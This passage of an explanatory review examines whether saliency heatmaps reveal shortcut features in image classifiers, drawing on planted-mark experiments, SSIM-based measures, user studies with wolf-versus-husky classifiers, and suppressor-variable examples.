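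### Planting the mark

They used hand radiographs in five age groups, knee radiographs in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they added a mark to the training images of a single class. For the hands, this was the "pre-puberty" class. There were three kinds of mark:

- a small hospital tag with the letters "MGH"
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blur over the background

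A network may ignore a mark even if it predicts the label, so Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the mark that the network f assigned to some class other than the marked class j. Then they added the mark and counted how many moved to j:

$$\text{Spurious score} = P\big(f(\text{image with mark}) = j \,\big|\, f(\text{image without mark}) \neq j\big)$$

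If the network assigns 100 radiographs to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding a tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.90. A network with a score above 0.85 counts as a spurious model. A normal model has to score below 0.1 for every class and all three marks, and networks in between count as neither.

The score comes from a direct intervention, so it gives a standard for judging the heatmaps. But the score counts only changed answers. A tag could shift a normal model's class scores without changing the top class, and a heatmap might correctly show that shift.

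### Which maps to compare

Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures, one of them in two versions. Each compares two heatmaps of the same picture. Two of the comparisons use an ideal map, which is bright on the mark and dark everywhere else.

| Measure | One map | The other map | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, marked image | Ideal map | The method finds the mark |
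| Cause for concern | Spurious model, unmarked image | Normal model, unmarked image | The method gives no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model, marked image | Spurious model, marked image | The two models look alike |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model, marked image | Ideal map | The method highlights a mark the model doesn't rely on |

The name "cause for concern" is confusing, because a high value means that a reader would see no cause for concern.

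The similarity of two maps is their structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares them in one small window at a time and averages the results. For a window with contents x and y, the standard formula is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance, and σ_xy is the covariance, which is large if both maps get brighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They base this rule on the scores of unrelated pictures, which are below 0.00023 for two images of random noise and below 0.005 for natural images.

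### The tag lights up in normal models too

They tested input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network. For hand radiographs with the tag, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
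|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row looks encouraging because a spurious model's heatmap for a tagged hand is fairly similar to a map of the tag alone. Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes.

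However, the maps of normal models also match the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. The useful signal is the gap between spurious and normal models, which is only 0.09 for input gradients and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. The gap almost disappears for the dog photographs, where the spurious models' maps score 0.71 to 0.88 and the normal models' maps score 0.73 to 0.81. With input gradients, the normal models score higher than the spurious ones (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag in the heatmap of a dog photograph is therefore very weak evidence that the network relies on it.

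One possible reason for the false alarms is that the tag has sharp edges, and some heatmap methods respond to edges whatever the network has learned. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the weights in the upper layers of a trained network with random ones, which destroyed its ability to classify. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. A method that can't distinguish a trained network from a partly random one is unlikely to distinguish a spurious model from a normal one.

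The index may also inflate the scores. In a window where both maps are almost black, only the constants in the formula matter, so the result is close to 1. The ideal map is black except for the tag, so any mostly dark map may agree with it over much of the picture. One could check this by comparing the ideal map with a normal model's map of an untagged hand. If that comparison also scored about 0.5, the normal models' scores would be weak evidence about the tag. None of the four measures includes this comparison.

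### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

The 2020 study reached a more favourable conclusion about heatmaps, but its experiment had no normal models for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network labelled sky as bird and bamboo as dog 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds.

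They compared the maps from 15 heatmap methods with two masks. The first spreads all the relevance evenly over the background. The second weights the first by a heatmap computed from the background without the animal.

Similarity to the weighted mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across all 15 methods. Similarity to the even mask ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 for 13 of them, but was only 0.063 and 0.075 for the other two, a squared version of SmoothGrad and a method called VarGrad. These two had the highest scores on the weighted mask (0.89 and 0.98). Squaring makes the brightest pixels stand out more, which may explain why their maps look so unlike an evenly bright background.

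The weighted mask is a lenient standard because it comes from the heatmap method under test. A high score means the map of the background stays much the same when an animal is in front of it. A method that always highlighted the edges of bamboo stems could score well, even for a network that ignored the bamboo. Ruling this out would require maps of the same pictures from a network trained on birds and dogs with varied backgrounds.

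Still, the result is reasonable evidence that the maps assign relevance to the background when a network depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues had chosen the background in advance, so they knew where to look, and in 2022 they gave this as the main difference between the two studies.

### The blur that the maps missed

Known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on blurred hand radiographs. It was 0.13 to 0.31 for knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs. So even someone who suspected blur would have had trouble confirming it with any of the four methods.

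A low score could also mean that the ideal map is wrong. For blur, this map covers the blurred area, but the network might instead detect blur from, for example, the border between the sharp hand and the soft background. A faithful heatmap would then show a thin outline and match the ideal map poorly. Whether or not the heatmap is faithful, a reader who saw an outline of a hand would probably think that the network was using the hand.

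The paper's figures for blur are inconsistent. Its appendix has a second set of scores for hand radiographs, under different names, in which the similarity to the ideal map for blur appears to be 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its text supports the low figures in the main results, and it cites earlier researchers who also found heatmaps ineffective for marks that are hard to see. But the discrepancy makes the size of the failure on blur less certain than the main results suggest.

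### What could a reader learn from an unmarked image?

The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of an engineer who has only images without the mark. With three of the four methods, the maps of untagged hands looked quite different once a network had learned to use the tag. The values for these methods, 0.35 to 0.39, count as weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule. The knee radiographs (0.32 to 0.35) and dog photographs (0.39 to 0.42) gave much the same result. Only guided backpropagation produced similar maps whether or not the network had learned to use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this measure that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag.

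This difference may have nothing to do with the tag. Two normal models that start from different random weights also produce different heatmaps. If their similarity is also only 0.37, the difference between a spurious and a normal model is not evidence that the tag affected the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have made this comparison, but they don't report it.

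Even if normal models closely resemble one another, so that the change is a real effect of the tag, the engineer has only one network and doesn't know what its maps would look like without the shortcut. If she had a normal model, she would probably just use that one instead. She also couldn't tell what the change meant, because the map of an untagged hand can be brighter on the wrist or dimmer on the fingers, but it can't highlight a tag that isn't there. So the conclusion that she couldn't identify the shortcut is right, but the tag's absence is enough to establish it, without the similarity scores.

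The situation is also unusually difficult. If the engineer's radiographs come from the same source as the training images, every pre-puberty hand will have a tag. She might notice it in the heatmaps without suspecting it beforehand, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Known-signal detection is the relevant measure when a shortcut is visible in the images but unknown to the reader. She would need to look at the heatmap for "pre-puberty", the class the tag supports, and recognise the bright corner as a problem. The user study in the same paper gives little reason to expect her to see it as a problem.

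Adebayo and colleagues found much the same limit in two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user illustrates with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes if someone tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. But the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, did not reveal that a network used the tag. The second ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues argue that this exposes a tag only if the user starts from a tagged test image.

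### Training a classifier to read the maps

A heatmap may contain information that people fail to see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, test this by having a second network, instead of a person, decide whether a heatmap came from a spurious or a normal model.

They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each kind of mark. They then trained the second network on maps from 70 spurious and 70 normal models, and tested it on maps that the remaining 30 of each produced for new images. The explainer divergence score is the second network's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

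The name comes from information theory. If P_s and P_n are the distributions of maps from spurious and normal models, the lowest possible loss for the second network, measured in bits, is

$$\text{Loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_s, P_n)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence D_JS is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The second network was often not accurate enough for its loss to be a good estimate of D_JS, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

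They first checked the score with artificial heatmaps. With maps of random noise, the second network was right 51% of the time, as it should be. The cause-for-concern value for the same maps was 0.996, hardly different from the 0.991 for ideal maps. So a measure based on SSIM can fail to show that a heatmap contains no information.

This seems to conflict with the near-zero similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured between noise images. The constants in the formula may be responsible. Take two unrelated windows with the same average brightness and the same variance v. Their covariance is zero, and the index becomes

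$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_2}{2v + c_2}$$

The result is 0.005 when v is 100 times c₂ and 0.98 when v is a hundredth of c₂. So two unrelated maps can seem completely different or nearly identical depending on the scale of their values. A rule such as "below 0.4 is weak" holds only for maps on the same scale as those used to set the rule.

The main experiments used small computer-drawn pictures of shapes. The mark was a square in one corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole picture. The table shows how often the second network was right about Integrated Gradients maps on dSprites, one of the two datasets.

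| Test image | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked class, with the mark | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| Marked class, without the mark | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| Other class, with the mark | 92% | 87% | 68% |
| Other class, without the mark | 59% | 69% | 61% |

On the other dataset, 3dshapes, accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every kind of image and every mark. Even the map of an unmarked picture from an unrelated class was enough to identify the spurious models. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in such maps.

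These results show that maps of unmarked images can contain evidence of a shortcut, but they don't give the engineer a usable test. The second network had learned from the maps of 70 models that relied on the same mark it was later tested on. Some of the test pictures lacked the mark, but a real hospital tag would also be unknown when the network was trained. A more relevant experiment would train the second network on maps from models that relied on squares and stripes, then test whether it could recognise models that relied on noise.

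The second network may also be partly detecting whether a model was trained on images with the mark, rather than whether it relies on the mark. According to Cardozo and colleagues' overview of the method, the normal models were trained on clean images, so the spurious models differ from them in both respects. To separate the two, one could train a third set of models on images where the mark appears equally often in every class and so doesn't help predict the class. If the second network also classified these models as spurious, its accuracy would overstate how much the maps reveal about shortcuts.

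### Looking for the mark in the training images

If the mark is missing from the test image, it must still be somewhere in the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore compute heatmaps on those instead. Their method works as follows:

1. For a test image and a training image, compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the network's weights θ. Each gradient shows how the weights would have to change to reduce the error on that image.
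2. Take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients as the influence score: $S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{train}),\ \nabla_\theta L(\text{test})\big)$. If S is positive, a small training step on the training image also reduces the loss on the test image. If S is negative, the step increases it.
3. Choose the training images with the highest or lowest scores.
4. Compute the derivative of S with respect to the pixels of the training image. This gives a map of the regions that account for its influence.

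The same training image can produce different maps for different test images. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the dog when the test image showed a dog, and the person when the test image showed a person.

To test the method on a shortcut, Bacha and George added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. Someone who saw only this map might conclude that the network had relied on the animal but misclassified it. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and on these the new map highlighted the square.

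This deals directly with the problem of the unmarked test image. It goes further than Adebayo and colleagues' argument about ranking training images, because it starts from an image without the mark. But the ranking alone proves little in this experiment, since if every training image of a sheep has a red square, any influential sheep image will have one too. Anyone who looked through the training images would have noticed the squares without a heatmap. The method would be more useful for a mark that is faint, or that appears in only a few of many thousands of images.

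The engineer in the original example might not be able to use it anyway, since she received a trained network and may not have the training images.

Bacha and George also checked whether the highlighted pixels affect what a network learns. They kept only the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest in a training image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the altered image for a single step. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the loss on the test image fell by an average of 0.078. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The highlighted pixels had a clear advantage when up to 60% were kept, but at 70% the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The maps therefore identify influential pixels, at least for the small network and images in this test.

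In another experiment, Bacha and George added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. The more dogs had the patch, the more often the network mistook ships with the same patch for dogs, and the more the maps of the training images concentrated on the patch. The test images contained the patch, so the experiment doesn't address the engineer's problem. Part of the trend in the maps may also arise because Bacha and George examined the ten most harmful training images for each ship, and when few dogs have a patch, fewer of those ten may have one to highlight.

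There is no false-alarm test comparable to the one with normal models. Since the method uses gradients, it could highlight a red square for its sharp edges alone. To check this, one could train a network on images where the square appears equally often on sheep and cows. The square would not help the network tell the animals apart, so the maps should not highlight it.

### A white circle on sunglasses

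A heatmap can also miss a planted mark that is in plain view, if the map doesn't come from the network under examination. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a separate network, the explainer, to produce heatmaps for a classifier. Its training uses two tests. In the deletion test, pixels disappear from the image in order of their brightness on the map, and the classifier's probability for the class t should fall quickly:

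$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(\text{image without its } k \text{ brightest pixels on the map}\big)$$

A low value is good. The insertion test adds the pixels to a blank or blurred picture in the same order, and a high value is good. Training uses blocks of pixels and a smooth approximation of the ranking. Once trained, the explainer produces a map in a single pass, without running the classifier again.

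Schinagl and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses, then training an existing ImageNet classifier further. The classifier's accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. They then used an explainer trained on the original classifier, which had not been trained on images with the circle, and the explainer's maps highlighted the usual features of sunglasses.

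The map looked plausible, but it could not have revealed the shortcut, because nothing in it came from the altered classifier. Schinagl and colleagues then adjusted the explainer for up to five steps on the test image, using the altered classifier for the deletion and insertion tests. With each step the map moved further towards the circle.

This result is promising because the adjustment depends on how the classifier's output changes when parts of the picture are removed, so sharp edges alone should not attract it. But the evidence consists of example images, all containing the circle, with no overall score. Schinagl and colleagues also don't show the same adjustment with the original classifier, where the map should stay on the sunglasses.

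## Wolves, huskies and snow: whether people draw the right conclusion from a heatmap

The tests with planted marks mostly compared heatmaps with other heatmaps. The engineer with the arthritis network has to interpret a heatmap, and even an accurate one won't help her if she misreads it. The best-known evidence that people can read them comes from a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them.

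### A classifier that looks for snow

Ribeiro and colleagues made a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on features from an existing neural network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

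They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, which picks out the patches that count most towards an answer, and answered the questions again.

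| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a big change, but the experiment made the task easy. Snow is conspicuous and easy to name. Both errors pointed to it, and 12 students had thought of it without seeing an explanation. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

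The study also had no good classifier for comparison, so a student who distrusted every classifier would have counted as a success. Seventeen of the 27 students did not trust the bad classifier before they saw the explanations.

### Rating a network for sale

Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study did include a normal network. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

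For the normal network, the median rating was 4 with input gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a network that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. With each kind of map, most testers said the spurious network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. Testers were firmer in rejecting a network trained on wrong labels (medians of 1, 2 and 1), but they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions and hardly used the maps.

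So people can notice that a heatmap looks odd and still not reject the network. They may have read the map correctly and decided that using the background doesn't matter as long as the network gets the breed right.

The blinded study that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2022 had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. One of two randomly assigned groups received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores from the concept-based method TCAV, influential training images, or only the predictions, and rated dog-breed networks for deployment on the same five-point scale. The table gives the median ratings.

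| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who were warned and given TCAV rejected the spurious network. That is correct if rejection means a median below the midpoint of the scale. But among unwarned participants, SmoothGrad lowered the median for the spurious network from 4 to 3, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. These heatmaps made people more doubtful, though not enough to reject the network. The paper does not mark the corresponding difference for warned participants as significant.

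TCAV's advantage is also less clear than it looks. With both TCAV and SmoothGrad, the spurious network's median rating was one point below the normal network's, whether or not people had been warned. The warning lowered TCAV users' ratings of both networks by a point, so it may have made them more suspicious in general without helping them tell the networks apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Among people who were warned but saw no explanations, the spurious network had the higher median, which is hard to explain except as noise or an effect of the particular predictions they saw.

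### Predicting the classifier's next answer

A recommendation depends on what someone understands about a network and on what they consider acceptable. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measure only the understanding. If a person has worked out the classifier's rule, they should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. The experiment, with participants recruited online, had these steps:

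1. The participant studies five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each.
2. The participant sees seven new photographs without heatmaps and predicts the classifier's answers.
3. The participant repeats both steps twice more.

One group saw no maps. Another saw maps that highlighted visually striking parts of the picture but had nothing to do with the classifier, in case people paid more attention when shown any map. Six other groups each saw one kind of real heatmap. Each group had about 30 people in each of three tasks, and no one was in more than one group.

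The first task used wolves and huskies, with a classifier biased in much the same way as Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so a participant who just named the animal would predict only about half of the classifier's answers. The second task used two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the classifier often confused, and again half of its answers were wrong.

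Colin and colleagues report a utility score:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without them}}$$

A score above 1 means the explanations helped. The full score combines the three tests by taking the area under a curve. The table gives the underlying accuracies, averaged over the three tests.

| Map shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
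|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Input gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

For the wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM helped most, with a utility of 1.34. SmoothGrad also did significantly better than no map, as did Occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes. For the leaves, the significant improvements came from input gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method helped with the foxes.

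The wolf results give a rough estimate of how many people understood the classifier. If everyone either knew the snow rule and predicted every answer correctly, or judged by the animal and got half of them right, then about 65% of the Grad-CAM group knew the rule, compared with 48% of the SmoothGrad group and 23% of those without maps. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, 44% of the students named snow or background before seeing the explanations and 93% did afterwards. The online workers had less training, and they had to apply the rule instead of just mentioning it.

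Colin and colleagues tried to explain why the maps failed on the foxes. They first considered faithfulness, but scores on the deletion test did not predict which maps helped people, and some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful. Simpler maps were more useful for the wolves and huskies, but simplicity did not explain the difference between tasks.

Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which region the classifier uses but not which feature of that region, the same limitation seen with eyeglasses in CelebA. This hardly matters for the biased wolf classifier, because the highlighted region contains snow for one class and grass for the other. It matters more if the maps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But this correlation comes from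 only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. For example, the wolf classifier follows one simple rule, while there may be no simple rule behind the fox errors.

If the explanation is right, people's success with snow is little evidence that they would notice shortcuts such as a slight blur or a colour cast. Those would be more like the foxes, because a reader could look at the right place and still not see what is wrong.

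*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with 465 participants, using explanations meant to show what a network responds to. Its method selects the few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's answer, then blurs parts of the picture until a feature switches off, and shows people the part that feature depends on. Participants predicted the network's answers better with this method than with two older concept-based methods, ACE and CRAFT. The difference was significant for wolves and huskies and for otters and beavers, but not for foxes.

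The fox result is a weak test of Colin and colleagues' account, because people in the new study already predicted 85.7% of the answers for foxes without any explanation, which left little room for improvement. There was plenty of room with the wolves and huskies, but ACE made almost no difference (68.7% with it, 68.2% without), so replacing heatmaps with concepts does not by itself make a shortcut easier to understand.

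### Misread maps and searches that stop early

Müller's (2024) systematic review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found the most consistent benefits of heatmaps in tasks that involved detecting bias. Across all tasks, 55% of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation reported a benefit, 30% a harm and 70% no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because many studies had several results. They don't show how large the effects were, the review set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

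Müller counts both of Adebayo and colleagues' user studies among those that found a benefit, although Adebayo and colleagues drew pessimistic conclusions from them. Müller's standard is whether people shown heatmaps rated the networks more appropriately, while Adebayo and colleagues' is whether those people rejected the faulty network.

The review also describes typical mistakes. Interviews by Balayn and colleagues found that people tend to assume highlighted features are relevant when the prediction is correct and irrelevant when it is wrong. Someone who read the wolf classifier's maps this way might accept snow as relevant when the classifier correctly labelled a wolf, but dismiss it as a slip when the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, even though both labels came from the same rule.

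In another study in the review, by Kim and colleagues, people could not always tell from heatmaps whether a network had used the content of an image or a caption in it. A further study found that heatmaps helped people recognise when a network relied on an artefact, but helped them less in recognising when it did not. This is a particular problem because the experiments with hospital tags showed that heatmaps can highlight a tag even when the network is normal.

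Balayn and colleagues found that even some experts settled on an apparent problem after a few examples and did not look for others. Müller describes this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who stopped after finding the copyright tag in the horse photographs would have missed the hurdles, which the same model also seemed to use.

Predicting the classifier's answers, as Colin and colleagues' participants had to, is a better check than looking at more maps if the reader only notices the maps that fit their suspicion. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on snow can choose new photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass, write down what the classifier should answer if the suspicion is right, and then run it. If it correctly recognises most of the animals, the suspicion is probably wrong, even if the first few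 maps highlighted the snow.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement arises partly because some shortcuts are easier to see than others. Snow can fill much of a photograph, while a tag takes up one corner and people may not recognize a blur as a feature. The kind of map matters too. Adebayo and colleagues used SmoothGrad and other gradient methods, but Grad-CAM's broad patches were the most useful for the wolves and huskies. It may be easier to see that a patch lies on the snow than to interpret scattered bright pixels.

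People may do better when they already suspect a shortcut, but the evidence from heatmap studies is weak. In the blinded study, the warning did not change SmoothGrad's medians. Ribeiro and colleagues gave no warning, but the two errors were a strong hint.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) prepares its participants much more. The instructions tell them about wolves and snow, then ask them to mark a model's spurious concepts, which appear as image patches or words. This can show whether people recognise a shortcut when told to look for one, but not whether they would look unprompted. For the image patches, the instructions also say to mark anything that does not focus on the correct object. Participants therefore don't have to decide whether using the background is acceptable, a question that may have made Adebayo and colleagues' testers hesitate.

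The choice of images can determine a study's result, however well people read the heatmaps. Ribeiro and colleagues included both a husky in snow and a wolf without it, and Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. If all the wolves had been in snow and all the huskies on grass, the maps could still have highlighted the snow, but no image would have shown that relying on it led to mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues do not make clear whether the dog photographs in their blinded study contained the planted mark. If they didn't, the heatmaps could not have highlighted it, and the participants' uncertainty would not be evidence that they misread the maps.

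Ribeiro and colleagues found that which examples people saw also mattered for text. They asked people to choose the better of two text classifiers from explanations of how each classified a few documents. People chose correctly more often when an algorithm had picked documents that covered many of the important words than when the documents were random. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to select images in a similar way.

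People who use a classifier in their work usually have to judge one case at a time, and heatmaps have helped less with this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own and 87.7% with an AI system's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. This fits Müller's finding that heatmaps seldom help people who have to classify the images themselves, although the experiment was not about bias.

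Clinicians did worse when the model was biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. They may not have realised what the model was relying on, since a heatmap can mark a bone without showing that its density mattered. An auditor could have compared the maps of many patients over 80 and noticed that they highlighted the same thing, but a clinician diagnosing one patient sees only that patient's map.

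## A two-feature classifier: when the highlighted feature does not predict the label

Snow and hospital tags worry people because they correlated with the label in training. But a classifier can also depend on a feature that is unrelated to the label, and a heatmap will highlight that too. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich, et al., 2023) demonstrates this with an example small enough to work out by hand.

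The label y is +1 or −1, each half of the time, and d is random noise unrelated to it. The classifier receives two features:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which equals y, so it is always right. A classifier that used only x₂ could do no better than chance. If it used only x₁, the best rule would be to predict the sign of x₁, which is wrong whenever the noise d has the opposite sign to the label and a larger magnitude. If d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, this rule is right 63% of the time. Adding x₂, which is useless on its own, raises accuracy to 100%. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable because a model can use it to suppress the noise in another feature.

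The table shows each feature's contribution (its weight times its value) when d is 3 or −3.

| y | d | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

In the first row, x₂ contributes almost as much as x₁, although it contains no information about the label. In the second row, x₂ has the larger contribution and supports the right answer, while x₁ counts against it. A heatmap of this row that kept only positive values would show just x₂.

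In the earlier classifier b + 2g, the background predicted the label for most birds and caused the errors on the rest. Here x₂ causes no errors in any group, but an unsigned heatmap would look just as suspicious.

### A background that corrects for the light

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) describes how this can happen in photographs. Parts of the background may reveal the general lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object.

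Suppose a network has to tell white birds from grey ones. A grey bird on a sunny day can look as bright as a white bird on a dull one, because the brightness of the bird's pixels (x₁) depends on both plumage and light. The brightness of the background (x₂) depends only on the light. A network that subtracts x₂ from x₁ can therefore recognise the plumage in any weather. Its heatmaps will highlight the background, and may look like those of a Waterbirds network that relies on lakes. But if someone removed the background to stop the network from using a supposed shortcut, it would get worse at recognising both kinds of bird.

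Whether this network relies on the background depends on what one changes. In the first row of the table, the score is 1. If the photographer retakes the picture in weaker light, so that d falls from 3 to 0, both features fall by 3 and the score stays at 1. If someone edits the file to brighten only the background, from 3 to 5, the score becomes 4 − 5 = −1 and the network's answer changes. The network relies on the brightness of the background pixels but not on the light in the scene. For this reason, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature.

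The correction works only if the bird and the background are in the same light. A shaded bird in front of a sunny meadow would have the same effect as the edited file, so anyone who finds a suppressor should test the network on such pictures before deciding whether to remove anything.

The same problem affects judgements about people. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose the disease more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. In hiring, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a model may give weight to a protected attribute because it exploits the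 attribute or because it removes the attribute's effect from other information, and the weight alone does not show which.

### Two readings of the same map

A map that highlights x₂ correctly shows that the model uses x₂, but a reader would be wrong to infer that x₂ is associated with the label. In the 2021 study, Wilming and colleagues distinguish the set of features that influence the model from the set statistically related to the label. Both x₁ and x₂ are in the first set, but only x₁ is in the second.

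Haufe and colleagues think that a heatmap method has to satisfy the second reading to be useful for finding shortcuts. They call this the statistical association property:

$$\text{the method marks } x_j \text{ as important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

Most common methods don't have this property. Wilming and colleagues worked out what each method returns for a more general version of the example, where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to x₂. (The published formula for Integrated Gradients contains squares that don't follow from the method's definition, but the conclusion still holds.) Tests that delete a feature and measure the loss of accuracy don't detect the problem, because deleting x₂ makes the classifier worse.

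The methods that assign no importance to x₂ use the training data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example the output is y, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

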